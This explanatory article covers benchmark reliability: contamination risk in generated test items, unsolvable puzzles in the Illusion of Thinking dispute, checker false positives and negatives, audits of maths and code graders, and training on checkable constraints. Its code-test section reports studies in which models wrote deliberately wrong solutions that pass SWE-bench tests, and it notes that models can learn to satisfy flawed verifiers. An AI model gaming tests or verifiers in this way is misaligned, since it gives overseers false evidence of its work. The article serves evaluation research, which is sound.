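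The paper's 95% confidence interval for the drop on AIME 2024, 11.4 to 17.0 points, understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the differences between models. All the models answered versions of the same 30 questions, and a different 30 might have produced quite a different drop.

Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-5 write harder questions by changing the calculation, which leaves no original answer to check against. The experts accepted 75.4% of these at first and 95.1% after repairs. Some questions had two possible readings, and some programs mishandled the boundary between whole numbers and fractions, so questions like these need review before use.

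On 14 questions from AIME 2024, the average score fell from 84.9% to 58.6% on the hardest modified versions. But modifying the olympiad problems in AMO-Bench made them easier, raising the average from 31.8% to 44.6%. One possible reason is that a program must be able to compute each answer, which favours problems that can be solved by systematic search rather than those that need an insight.

### How many different items there are

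Srivastava and colleagues argue that contamination is negligible because each of their generators has more than 10¹⁵ possible inputs. If the training data contained 10¹² items, the chance that it included any given test item would be less than

10¹² / 10¹⁵ = 0.001

For a test of 1,000 items, this allows about a 63% chance of at least one match. One match would do little harm, since a single memorised answer changes the score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

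The argument requires every item to be equally likely and every input to give a different item. The second condition fails for some tasks. According to the paper's detailed description, the N-Queens generator takes only the board size. With nine board sizes, from 4 to 12, and 64-bit seeds, it would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ possible inputs but only nine different puzzles. A model that had memorised one solution for each size would get full marks.

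Elsewhere the paper allows N-Queens puzzles to start with extra constraints and puts the number of puzzles above 10¹². It gives the same figure for Boolean SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. That figure is only a thousandth of 10¹⁵. If the training data contained 10¹² random draws from a set of 10¹² puzzles, it would include about 63% of the test puzzles.

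10¹² is also far too high for N-Queens if the constraints are queens already on the board. Boards of size 4 to 12 have 18,104 solutions in total. Every solvable puzzle is one of these solutions with some queens removed, so there are at most about 65 million puzzles.

| Generator | Different items |
|---|---|
| Lists of eight numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 | about 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| The same lists, ignoring order | about 6.4 × 10²¹ |
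| N-Queens, sizes 4 to 12, with some queens placed | at most 6.5 × 10⁷ |
| N-Queens, sizes 4 to 12, empty boards | 9 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 3 to 8 disks, all starting on one peg | 6 |

The second row matters for a task such as addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't change the answer. The set is still far too large to memorise.

For Tower of Hanoi, the paper claims more than 10¹⁸ versions, partly by renaming the pegs, but its detailed description has only the six puzzles in the table. A search for exact copies would miss a puzzle with renamed pegs, but a model that can already produce the moves only has to substitute the names. The paper estimates that all the solutions fit in about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte.

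The first condition, that all items are equally likely, also fails. Textbooks and websites repeat the eight-queens puzzle far more often than a random list of eight numbers. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that uneven and duplicated training data raises the risk. But a real training set is unlikely to hold a trillion items from one of these generators, so for lists of numbers the true risk is much lower than 0.001.

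A test builder can estimate the size of a set by looking for duplicates in a sample. The builder first puts the items in a standard form, for example by sorting lists and giving the pegs fixed names. If M items are equally likely, a sample of K should contain about K² / (2M) matching pairs. Finding no matches among a million items would suggest that M is at least 170 billion.

A large set of possible items doesn't help if the developer knows which ones the test will use. The main BeyondBench results all use seed 42, which the researchers published, so a new test needs a new seed. Even with a new seed, developers can still train a model on the same task family. When Srivastava and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on items from a different seed, its overall score rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. They regard such gains as genuine learning.

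### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size, including Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing. They compared reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, with standard versions. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have the same fundamental limitations as standard ones but reach them on larger puzzles.

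Some of the large puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents must cross in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the crossing is possible only if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. A three-seat boat can therefore carry at most five pairs across, but the Apple study also set puzzles with more pairs and counted every failure against the model.

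A solver would have caught this. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a puzzle with N pairs of people has 2^(2N+1) possible positions, since each person and the boat must be on one of two banks. For six pairs that is 8,192, many of which break the rules. A program can search them all in a fraction of a second.

Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, but the solution can be too long to write out. At 12 tokens a move, a 15-disk solution takes about 393,000 tokens, far more than the models could produce. Even a model with a perfect method would score zero if it had to list every move.

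*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised both problems. It recommended checking that puzzles are solvable, separating reasoning from output limits, and accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves. It also objected to measuring difficulty by the length of the solution. Moving ten disks takes 1,023 moves, but each follows from a simple rule, whereas a river crossing can be short and still require a search. Swapping ten checkers of each colour, another of the four puzzles, takes only 120 moves by the formulas in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026).

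Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and The Decoder reports that its human co-author never intended it as a serious rebuttal. But the errors it identified in the test are real. Lawrence Chan, whom The Decoder quotes, asked more broadly why anyone should judge the model without tools such as a code interpreter, since chatbots usually come with them.

The errors don't explain all the failures. In the river crossing, the models seldom made more than five valid moves before an illegal one, and an illegal move is a mistake even in a puzzle with no solution. In the BeyondBench tests, most open models failed at Tower of Hanoi with six disks, which needs only 63 moves, or about 750 tokens. So the models of 2025 did have trouble carrying out long procedures. The solvable puzzles are fair evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

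### Comparing public and private seeds

Generators can also help detect leaks of test items into training data. The evaluator draws two groups of seeds at random, generates items from both with the same settings, then publishes one set of items and keeps the other private. The two sets differ in difficulty only by chance, so if a later model does clearly better on the public items, it has probably trained on them. GSM1k made a similar comparison, but with problems written by people.

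PARAMETR-Bench, a 2026 set of physics data-analysis tasks, has begun a test of this kind. Its developer published four seeds and the images and tables they generate, hoping that future models would train on them, and kept four other seeds private. Four current models attempted the tasks from both groups in May 2026 as a baseline. There is no result yet because the test requires models trained on data collected after the release.

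The number of items needed depends on the size of the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level,

items in each group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's true success rates on the two groups. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 public items and as many private ones. Between 90% and 95%, about 430 of each are enough, because results vary less near the top of the scale.

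With four tasks and four seeds, PARAMETR-Bench has only 16 items in each group. It grades them on a total of about 1,900 criteria, but these aren't independent, because a mistake early in an analysis can make the model fail many later ones. If the correlation between criteria on the same item were just 0.1, the 1,900 would provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect would be about 16 points. Adding seeds would shrink that gap much more than adding criteria would.

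PARAMETR-Bench uses a model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The generator fills in the grading criteria from the true values in the data, such as the range a galaxy's redshift should fall in. A rule could check such a number if the tested model had to report it in a fixed format. The judge's biases should affect both groups of seeds about equally, so the groups can still be compared, though random grading errors make a gap between them harder to detect.

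The comparison can't detect practice on the whole task family, which would probably raise scores on the public and private items equally.

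## Measuring the checker's own errors

A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, even when that verdict is wrong. If a maths checker doesn't recognise that 0.5 equals 1/2, running it again won't fix the error, and adding more questions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. A test builder has to compare some of the checker's verdicts with whether the answers were actually correct to find out how far off the score is.

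### Two error rates and a correction

A checker can reject a correct answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. "Correct" here means only that the answer meets the requirement the checker is supposed to test. Two numbers describe its accuracy:

- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct answers that it accepts.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

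If a model is right in a share p of its answers, then p × TPR of all its answers are correct and accepted, and (1 − p) × FPR are wrong and accepted. Together these make up the score:

observed pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for the true rate gives

p = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of checker errors. They cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. If a model scores 80% with that checker, its true accuracy is 0.80 / 0.896, or about 89%.

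The denominator, TPR − FPR, is the fraction of a real difference between two models that remains in their measured scores. In the same test, a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table applies both sets of error rates to two hypothetical models.

| True rate | Score from the rule | Score from the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 78.8% |

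The two graders give the weaker model similar scores because the judge's false positives partly offset its false negatives. But the judge shrinks the ten-point gap between the models to five points, while the rule shrinks it only to nine. A test using the judge would need about three times as many questions as one using the rule to detect the difference between the models.

False positives raise the scores of weak models most, because weak models give more wrong answers. A false positive rate of 5% adds 4.5 points to the score of a model that is right 10% of the time, but only 0.5 points to the score of one that is right 90% of the time.

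The correction also depends on how well the test builder knows the error rates. Suppose a checker accepts 90 of 100 sampled correct answers. Its TPR could plausibly be anything from 83% to 94%, so an observed score of 80% could mean a true rate anywhere from 85% to 97%.

### When the errors differ between models

If a checker has the same error rates for every model and accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, its mistakes shrink the gaps between models' scores but don't change their ranking. If the error rates differ between models, the ranking can reverse. Suppose model A is right 85% of the time and model B 90%. The checker accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects 4% of A's correct answers and 20% of B's, perhaps because B writes its answers in a form that the checker's author didn't expect. A then scores 81.6% and B scores 72%.

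A: 0.85 × 0.96 = 81.6%

B: 0.90 × 0.80 = 72.0%

The worse model now leads by almost ten points. If the checker has no false positives, the order reverses whenever its true positive rate on B's outputs is less than 94.4% (85/90) of its rate on A's.

Stronger models may be more exposed to this problem. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had models answer 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran widely used rule-based checkers on the answers. One checker accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models, averaging 92% for two reasoning models. The researchers attribute this to stronger models solving harder questions, whose answers are harder for a rule to compare.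 If the checker in the example accepted 92% of B's correct answers instead of 80%, B would stay ahead, but its measured lead would be 1.2 points instead of the true 5.

Huang and colleagues report recall, which is another name for TPR, and precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. For the larger reasoning model's maths answers, precision was about 99% or higher with all three checkers, while recall ranged from 78% to 95%. On questions from general science and other fields, recall fell to between 35% and 58%. The correct answers rejected included 45° where the reference was π/4, and a formula written out in full where the reference used a symbol for it.

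High precision doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the checker accepts 792 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 99%, but its false positive rate is 8%. Precision is high mainly because only 10% of the model's answers were wrong.

### Xin's audit of four maths checkers

GPT-4o's labels could themselves be wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids the need for labels by constructing answers whose correctness is known in advance. The method, called metamorphic testing, rewrites a reference answer without changing its meaning, for example by adding a full stop. A checker that rejects the rewrite has made a mistake. The method also produces rewrites that do change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, and accepting one of these is also a mistake.

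The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite and 4,990 reference answers. A program generated 2,000 of those answers because real datasets contain few sets and intervals. Four checkers produced 307,420 results, including crashes and timeouts. Xin counted an error against a checker only for forms of answer that it claims to handle. For instance, if a program only tidies text, failing to find an answer inside a longer reply didn't count as an error. Deciding what each checker claims to handle takes judgement, so Xin published the decisions.

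Two of the checkers use the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings. One reads LaTeX, a notation for typing mathematics, and the other reads plain expressions. The table covers only rewrites that keep the meaning.

| Checker | Accepted, out of all rewrites | Coverage | Accepted, out of those it judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Three-step checker (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
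| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

Coverage is the share of answers on which a checker returns any verdict. The three-step checker accepted every correct rewrite that it judged, but it crashed or timed out on the rest, including every set and every unreduced fraction. It needs a better way to read answers, while the other checkers need better ways to compare them. A checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false positive rate of zero, so Xin gives no error rate where a checker returned no verdicts.

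The checkers behind the range from 53.8% to 95.2% were scored on different numbers of rewrites, from 22,953 to 31,266, because they differ in what they are supposed to handle. Xin's description of the range as a difference on identical inputs is therefore not quite right. On answers from real datasets alone, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%, and the three-step checker moves slightly ahead of the text normaliser. That is still a very large difference for programs that are all meant to decide whether two answers are equal.

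The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites that kept the meaning. Nearly half of those disagreements involved forms that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to handle, such as LaTeX fractions. On forms that both settings are meant to handle, they still disagreed about 36% of the time. Two research groups could therefore both use Math-Verify and report different scores for the same model.

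Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's errors and 74.1% of the plain-expression setting's. Both settings rejected a correct fraction when it had a full stop after it. Xin concludes that most of the errors are easy to fix and have little to do with difficult mathematics. But about half of the rewrites were changes of this kind, which inflates their share of the errors. The LaTeX setting rejected these rewrites and rewritten sets at almost the same rate (37.2% and 37.5%). Which problem matters more depends on what real models write, which the audit didn't measure.

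The three-step checker also accepted some wrong answers. Its second step treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01% of the reference answer. This tolerance suits rounded decimals but not whole numbers. The step rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. The average false positive rate for off-by-one answers, 16.0%, doesn't show this difference.

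On a test of multiplying two three-digit numbers, every correct answer is at least 10,000, so this checker would accept an off-by-one answer to any question. For 999 × 999 = 998,001, it would accept anything within 99 of the right answer. Requiring exact equality when the reference is a whole number would fix this.

### How often real correct answers fail

To find out how often a checker wrongly rejects real answers, someone has to examine the rejections. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each. They took the 226,000 answers that followed the required format but failed a popular rule-based checker, and asked two other models to grade them again. Both models judged 87,000 of these answers (38.5%) correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those by hand and agreed that 199 were correct.

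The figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses as the paper's abstract says. The false negative rate must be much lower, because the model also gave many correct answers that passed. If the checker was right to accept all of the roughly 774,000 other responses, it rejected about 10% of the correct ones. The rate would be higher if many of those other responses were wrong or had no answer in the required format.

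The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as a range written as an interval in one and as an inequality in the other. In one source of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were mistakes.

Rule-based checkers wrongly reject more answers outside maths. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, collected questions in fields such as physics, chemistry and finance. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, a rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2%. It rejected "4.9 N·m" because the reference was "4.9 J", although 1 N·m equals 1 J. A small model that Ma, Liu and colleagues had trained as a verifier accepted 78.7%, but its training on Gemini's verdicts gave it an advantage in a test of agreement with Gemini.

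Huang and colleagues ran Math-Verify on answers to questions from the same collection and found a recall of 47%, more than twice as high. They used answers from one model and had GPT-4o decide which were right. A published error rate is therefore a poor substitute for measuring a checker on the answers it will grade.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A checker that compares answers usually fails anything it doesn't recognise, which leads to false negatives. Software tests often produce false positives instead, because a faulty program passes unless one of the tests exposes its mistake.

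In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests for 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A solution counted only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the official fix when a program ran both on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a solution for 11 of the tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. Gupta and Joshi give an earlier figure of 28.5%, which Rajan has since lowered because some of the supposedly wrong solutions were the official fix.

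These percentages measure how many tasks have a gap that a determined attacker can find, not the false positive rate, so they depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. A solution that behaves differently isn't always wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4, the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the bug report for only 4 of the 49 tasks. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

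Solutions that nobody designed to cheat are wrong less often. Rajan took 873 solutions that had passed the tests in another set of tasks but differed from the official fix. A model reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong. A second model agreed on 56 of those and judged another 32 wrong. On the public leaderboard of the DeepSWE benchmark, model review found 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 that had passed. No person checked these judgements.

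Adding more tests can catch errors the original tests miss, but the new tests can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of the MBPP exercises in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong.

SWE-bench Verified also has tests that reject correct solutions. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required unnecessary details of the solution. One test failed correct solutions that didn't name a function `get_annotation`, though that name wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked extra features. For example,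 one bug report described a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model. Still, it amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, plus whatever it gained by guessing the missing details or having memorized them in training. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks with faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On a task whose tests required an unmentioned parameter, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized when the software introduced that parameter.

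OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged and judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken. Many had overly strict tests, but for 9.4% of the benchmark the engineers' most common complaint was that incomplete solutions could pass. Rajan reports that the benchmark's maintainers then spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. Rajan tested 100 tasks from the repaired version and still found 23 that accepted a wrong solution.

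### Finding the errors

Test builders can use Xin's method on their own checkers. It needs no labels, and most of the time goes into thinking of useful rewrites. The table shows the method applied to the earlier Python checker, which tests whether a summary has exactly five sentences. Each rewrite starts from a summary that passes.

| Change to the summary | Right verdict | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
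| Put it in a code fence | Pass | Pass |
| Change the straight quotation marks in `called it "safe."` to curly ones | Pass | Fail |
| Start the second sentence with "iPhone sales" | Pass | Fail |
| Join two sentences with a semicolon | Fail | Fail |
| Join two sentences with a semicolon and start another with "Prof. Lee" | Fail | Pass |

The second and third summaries obey every instruction in the prompt, so the checker is wrong about both. Adding curly quotation marks to the search pattern fixes one error. The other is harder to fix, because the checker relies on a capital letter or a digit to recognise a new sentence. In the last summary, the checker counts the full stop after "Prof" as the end of a sentence, and this extra sentence makes up for the missing one.

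Rewrites reveal only the faults that somebody thinks to test for, and they don't show how often those faults occur in practice. To measure that, people need to label a sample of real answers by hand, without seeing the checker's verdicts, which might influence them.

Anand and Chattaraj tested 19 of the 22 constraint checkers in their study of stacked instructions against about 500 labels. They found that the checker for titles of at most ten words had been counting the opening line of a code fence as a short title. They corrected it and graded their saved answers again. After that, 18 of the checkers matched every label. The other one, which tests for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected 3 of 15 answers.

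A sample of 15 labels can miss quite common errors. A checker that agrees with all 15 could still be wrong up to about 18% of the time, and one that agrees with 12 could have a true agreement rate anywhere from 55% to 93%.

It is usually best to sample accepted and rejected answers separately, because a random sample may contain very few of one kind. Suppose a checker accepts 800 of a model's 1,000 answers. People label 100 of the accepted answers and find that 99 are correct, then label 100 of the rejected ones and find that 45 are correct. The true rate is about

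0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 88.2%

with a margin of error of roughly 2 points. This calculation doesn't need TPR or FPR, but it can supply them. The estimates are 792 correct answers accepted and 90 rejected, so TPR is about 90%. FPR is about 7%, though it rests on a single wrong answer in the sample and could be anything from 1% to 28%.

Labelling 200 answers takes a little over three hours at a minute each. Anyone comparing models should repeat the labelling for each one, since the checker's error rate may differ between them. Software takes far more work to check. OpenAI's first audit had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks, which makes at least 828 reviews.

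### Repairs and their side effects

When a checker rejects too many correct answers, a test builder can send only the rejections to a model for a second opinion. Xu and colleagues' TinyV does this with a small trained model, and Huang and colleagues tested several others. The rule still handles the easy cases, so this costs less than having a model grade everything. If the model accepts a share a of the correct answers that the rule rejected, and a share b of the wrong ones, then

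new TPR = TPR + (1 − TPR) × a

new FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR) × b

Both rates can only rise, so the second opinion reduces false negatives at the risk of more false positives. On the hardest maths dataset in Huang and colleagues' study, adding a small general-purpose reasoning model raised recall from 87.7% to 90.3% but lowered precision from 98.8% to 95.4%, which means the share of accepted answers that were wrong almost quadrupled. The verifier that Ma and colleagues had trained did better, with a recall of 97.6% and a precision of 98.0%.

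Using a model for a second opinion also reintroduces some weaknesses of model judges. When Huang and colleagues submitted meaningless symbols, such as a single bracket, as the answer, one small maths model accepted them 44.4% of the time. Verifiers that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool, and one accepted only 0.2%. This is a greater risk when developers use a verifier to train a model, because the model can learn to produce whatever the verifier accepts.

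When Huang and colleagues used the general-purpose reasoning model in training, it increased training time by 25.7%. Gupta and Joshi put the increase for TinyV at 6% and point out that its false positive rate is unknown.

This method doesn't help with tests that accept wrong programs, because those programs never reach the model. Such tests need additions that the official solution passes and a known wrong solution fails. The official solution failed most of the tests that a language model wrote for Rajan's study, and discarding those tests wasn't enough. A model judge then predicted which of the remaining tests would catch the wrong solution, but when Rajan ran the tests, 16 of the 42 predictions that could be checked were false.

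Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan's earlier finding that this kind of repair fixed 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60. In the revised study, the judge marked 7 tasks as repaired, but the tests confirmed only one.

### What to report

Xin recommends publishing the checker's name, version, settings and supporting software along with its coverage, and Gupta and Joshi add its error rates with intervals. Supporting software matters because the same version of a checker can behave differently with another version of a component. For the example above, with the addition of two answers on which the checker timed out, a report could look like this:

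| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Checker | Version 1.2, with a link to the code |
| Settings and software | Python 3.12, time limit of five seconds |
| Coverage | 998 of 1,000 answers, with two timeouts counted as rejections |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 1 of 100 (95% interval: 0.2% to 5.4%) |
| Correct answers among those rejected | 45 of 100 (36% to 55%) |
| Score | 80% observed, 88% corrected (86% to 90%) |

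Evaluators should report how they treat missing verdicts and missing tasks, because leaving either out can change the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives results for the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that Epoch AI has validated on its own computers. A model that solved 400 of those 484 would score 82.6%. On all 500 tasks, it could score from 80.0% to 83.2%, so a two-point lead over a model tested on the full set might not be real.

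Publishing the model's raw answers lets other people check these figures. It also lets anyone who finds a fault in the checker correct the scores without running the model again.

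## When models are trained on the rules

Even a checker that makes no errors can give a misleading score if a developer has trained the model to satisfy it. New test items don't prevent this, because a developer can make practice items from a public template or generator and grade them with the test's own checker.

### From grader to reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practises on prompts and a checker rewards the answers that pass. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, applied it to constraints like IFEval's. They took requests from a public training set, attached constraints to each, and had the model write 16 answers per prompt. A training algorithm called GRPO then compared the rewards within each group of answers:

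advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers meet the constraint and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing answer about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model of that name, therefore leaves such prompts out.

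Nobody has to write or rate answers, so training takes few resources. Pyatkin and colleagues mostly used 60,000 to 100,000 generated prompts, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight graphics processors.

Developers describe this kind of practice openly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which covers an earlier NVIDIA model, reports training on synthetic prompts with one to ten constraints from IFEval's list. The developers added 60,000 prompts that pair real user requests with constraints from the same list. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses 14,000 prompts with constraints that Python code can check, and reports the trained model's IFEval and IFBench scores.

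The filters that developers use to remove test material don't catch this practice, and some ignore it by design. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks, including IFEval. Its filter looked for copies of particular test prompts and ignored similar templates. It removed 27 prompts, none because of IFEval. The filter in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also searches for paraphrases, and its model judge treats leaked answers and methods as contamination but a shared style as harmless.

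### New constraints in IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues wanted to know whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only the 25 types in IFEval. They wrote 58 new types, each with a checker, and attached them to 300 real user requests that had never been public. People checked that each constraint suited its request. One new type requires two statements for every question, and others involve counting words or copying part of the prompt. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 256 of the prompts have one constraint and 44 have two, so each type appears about six times on average.

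When the IFBench benchmark came out in July 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, as did some with only 2 billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The table combines figures that developers published in 2026 with results from *IFBench Benchmark*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Alibaba's Qwen team included competitors' models in an August comparison.

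| Model | IFBench | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (medium effort) | 83.3% | Artificial Analysis |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 82.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 82.9% | NVIDIA |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.8% | Qwen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | Qwen |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.5% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.2% | Qwen |

In June 2026, the website LLM Stats listed Qwen3.5-27B as the best open model on IFEval, with a score of 95.0%. GPT-5 had already scored 95.9% in 2025, so there is little room for improvement.

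In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. The top three scores in the table differ by 0.4 points, or about one prompt in 300. Further down, the differences are large but don't match the models' general ability. Claude Fable 5 led the overall index in June, yet Nemotron-Cascade 2, with only 30 billion parameters, scored 19 points higher on IFBench. Different test settings may explain some of the gap, and another likely cause is how much each model was trained on checkable constraints. A strong model may also prioritize the user's request over an awkward constraint.

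### Overfitting or harder constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between models' scores on IFEval and IFBench to overfitting, meaning that models had learned IFEval's constraints without learning to follow new ones. A simpler explanation is that IFBench's constraints are harder. The researchers deliberately included challenging ones and, unlike GSM1k's writers, didn't match the difficulty of the earlier test. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

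An experiment can separate the two by keeping the test the same and changing only the training. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with the numbers in IFEval's constraints. For "at most N sentences", for example, the test used values of N from 1 to 20. They trained versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, in three ways:

- on the same range of numbers as the test
- on a wider range that included the test's
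- on a separate range, such as 20 to 40.

The version trained on separate numbers consistently scored lower than the other two. All three were given the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. Training on the test's own numbers had raised the score. Training on the wider range worked as well as training on the test's own range, and often better.

A related experiment started with 29 new training constraints, called IFTrain, which appear in neither benchmark. The researchers then added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's constraint types. IFEval accuracy was highest with all 25, while IFBench accuracy depended much less on how many they added. If practice on IFEval's constraints mainly taught a general skill, adding more of them should have helped more on IFBench too.

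These experiments show that overfitting happens, at least in one small model. They don't show how much of the gap it explained for GPT-4.1 or Claude, whose training data is secret. Finding out would require writing new constraints as hard as IFEval's and testing the same models on them. Before the extra training, Tülu beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval, 81.1% to 74.7%, but lost to it on IFBench, 25.5% to 31.3%. This reversal hints that IFBench isn't just a harder version of the same test, because a harder version should usually keep the models in the same order. However, a six-point difference on 300 prompts could be chance.

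The full training, with IFTrain and IFEval constraints together, had these effects on Tülu:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraints included in the training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | Constraints not included in the training | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Quality of answers, according to a model judge | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 84.3 | 83.2 |
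| MMLU | General knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The 19-point rise on IFBench means the model learned something it could apply to new constraint types. Its accuracy on constraints about words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. But the same researchers wrote both sets of constraints, and they designed IFTrain to teach skills models lacked, such as copying and counting, which IFBench also tests. IFBench therefore measures how well the training carries over to new but fairly similar templates. The 12-point drop on AlpacaEval suggests that the model met more constraints partly by writing worse answers.

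How the checker is used in training also matters. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO, which rewards the model's own attempts, with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. To make the pairs, the checker sorted answers from five other models into passes and failures. With the same prompts and starting model, GRPO beat DPO by about ten points on the familiar constraints in IFEval (89.65% to 79.67%), but by only about one point on the new constraints in IFBench (30.6% to 29.3%).

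### Small changes to familiar prompts

IFBench changes the constraint types, whereas *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps IFEval's types and makes small changes to the prompts. Its benchmark, IFEval++, has nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three rephrase the prompt, three add a compatible instruction that the checker ignores, and three change the constraint or the task. For example, a variant of the last kind might change a request for a blog post about sleep from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

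The researchers score each group of similar prompts with a measure called reliable@k:

reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k prompts in the group, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark's main result is the average of reliable@10 over all 541 groups, each consisting of the original prompt and its nine variants.

| Model | IFEval | reliable@10 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
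| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

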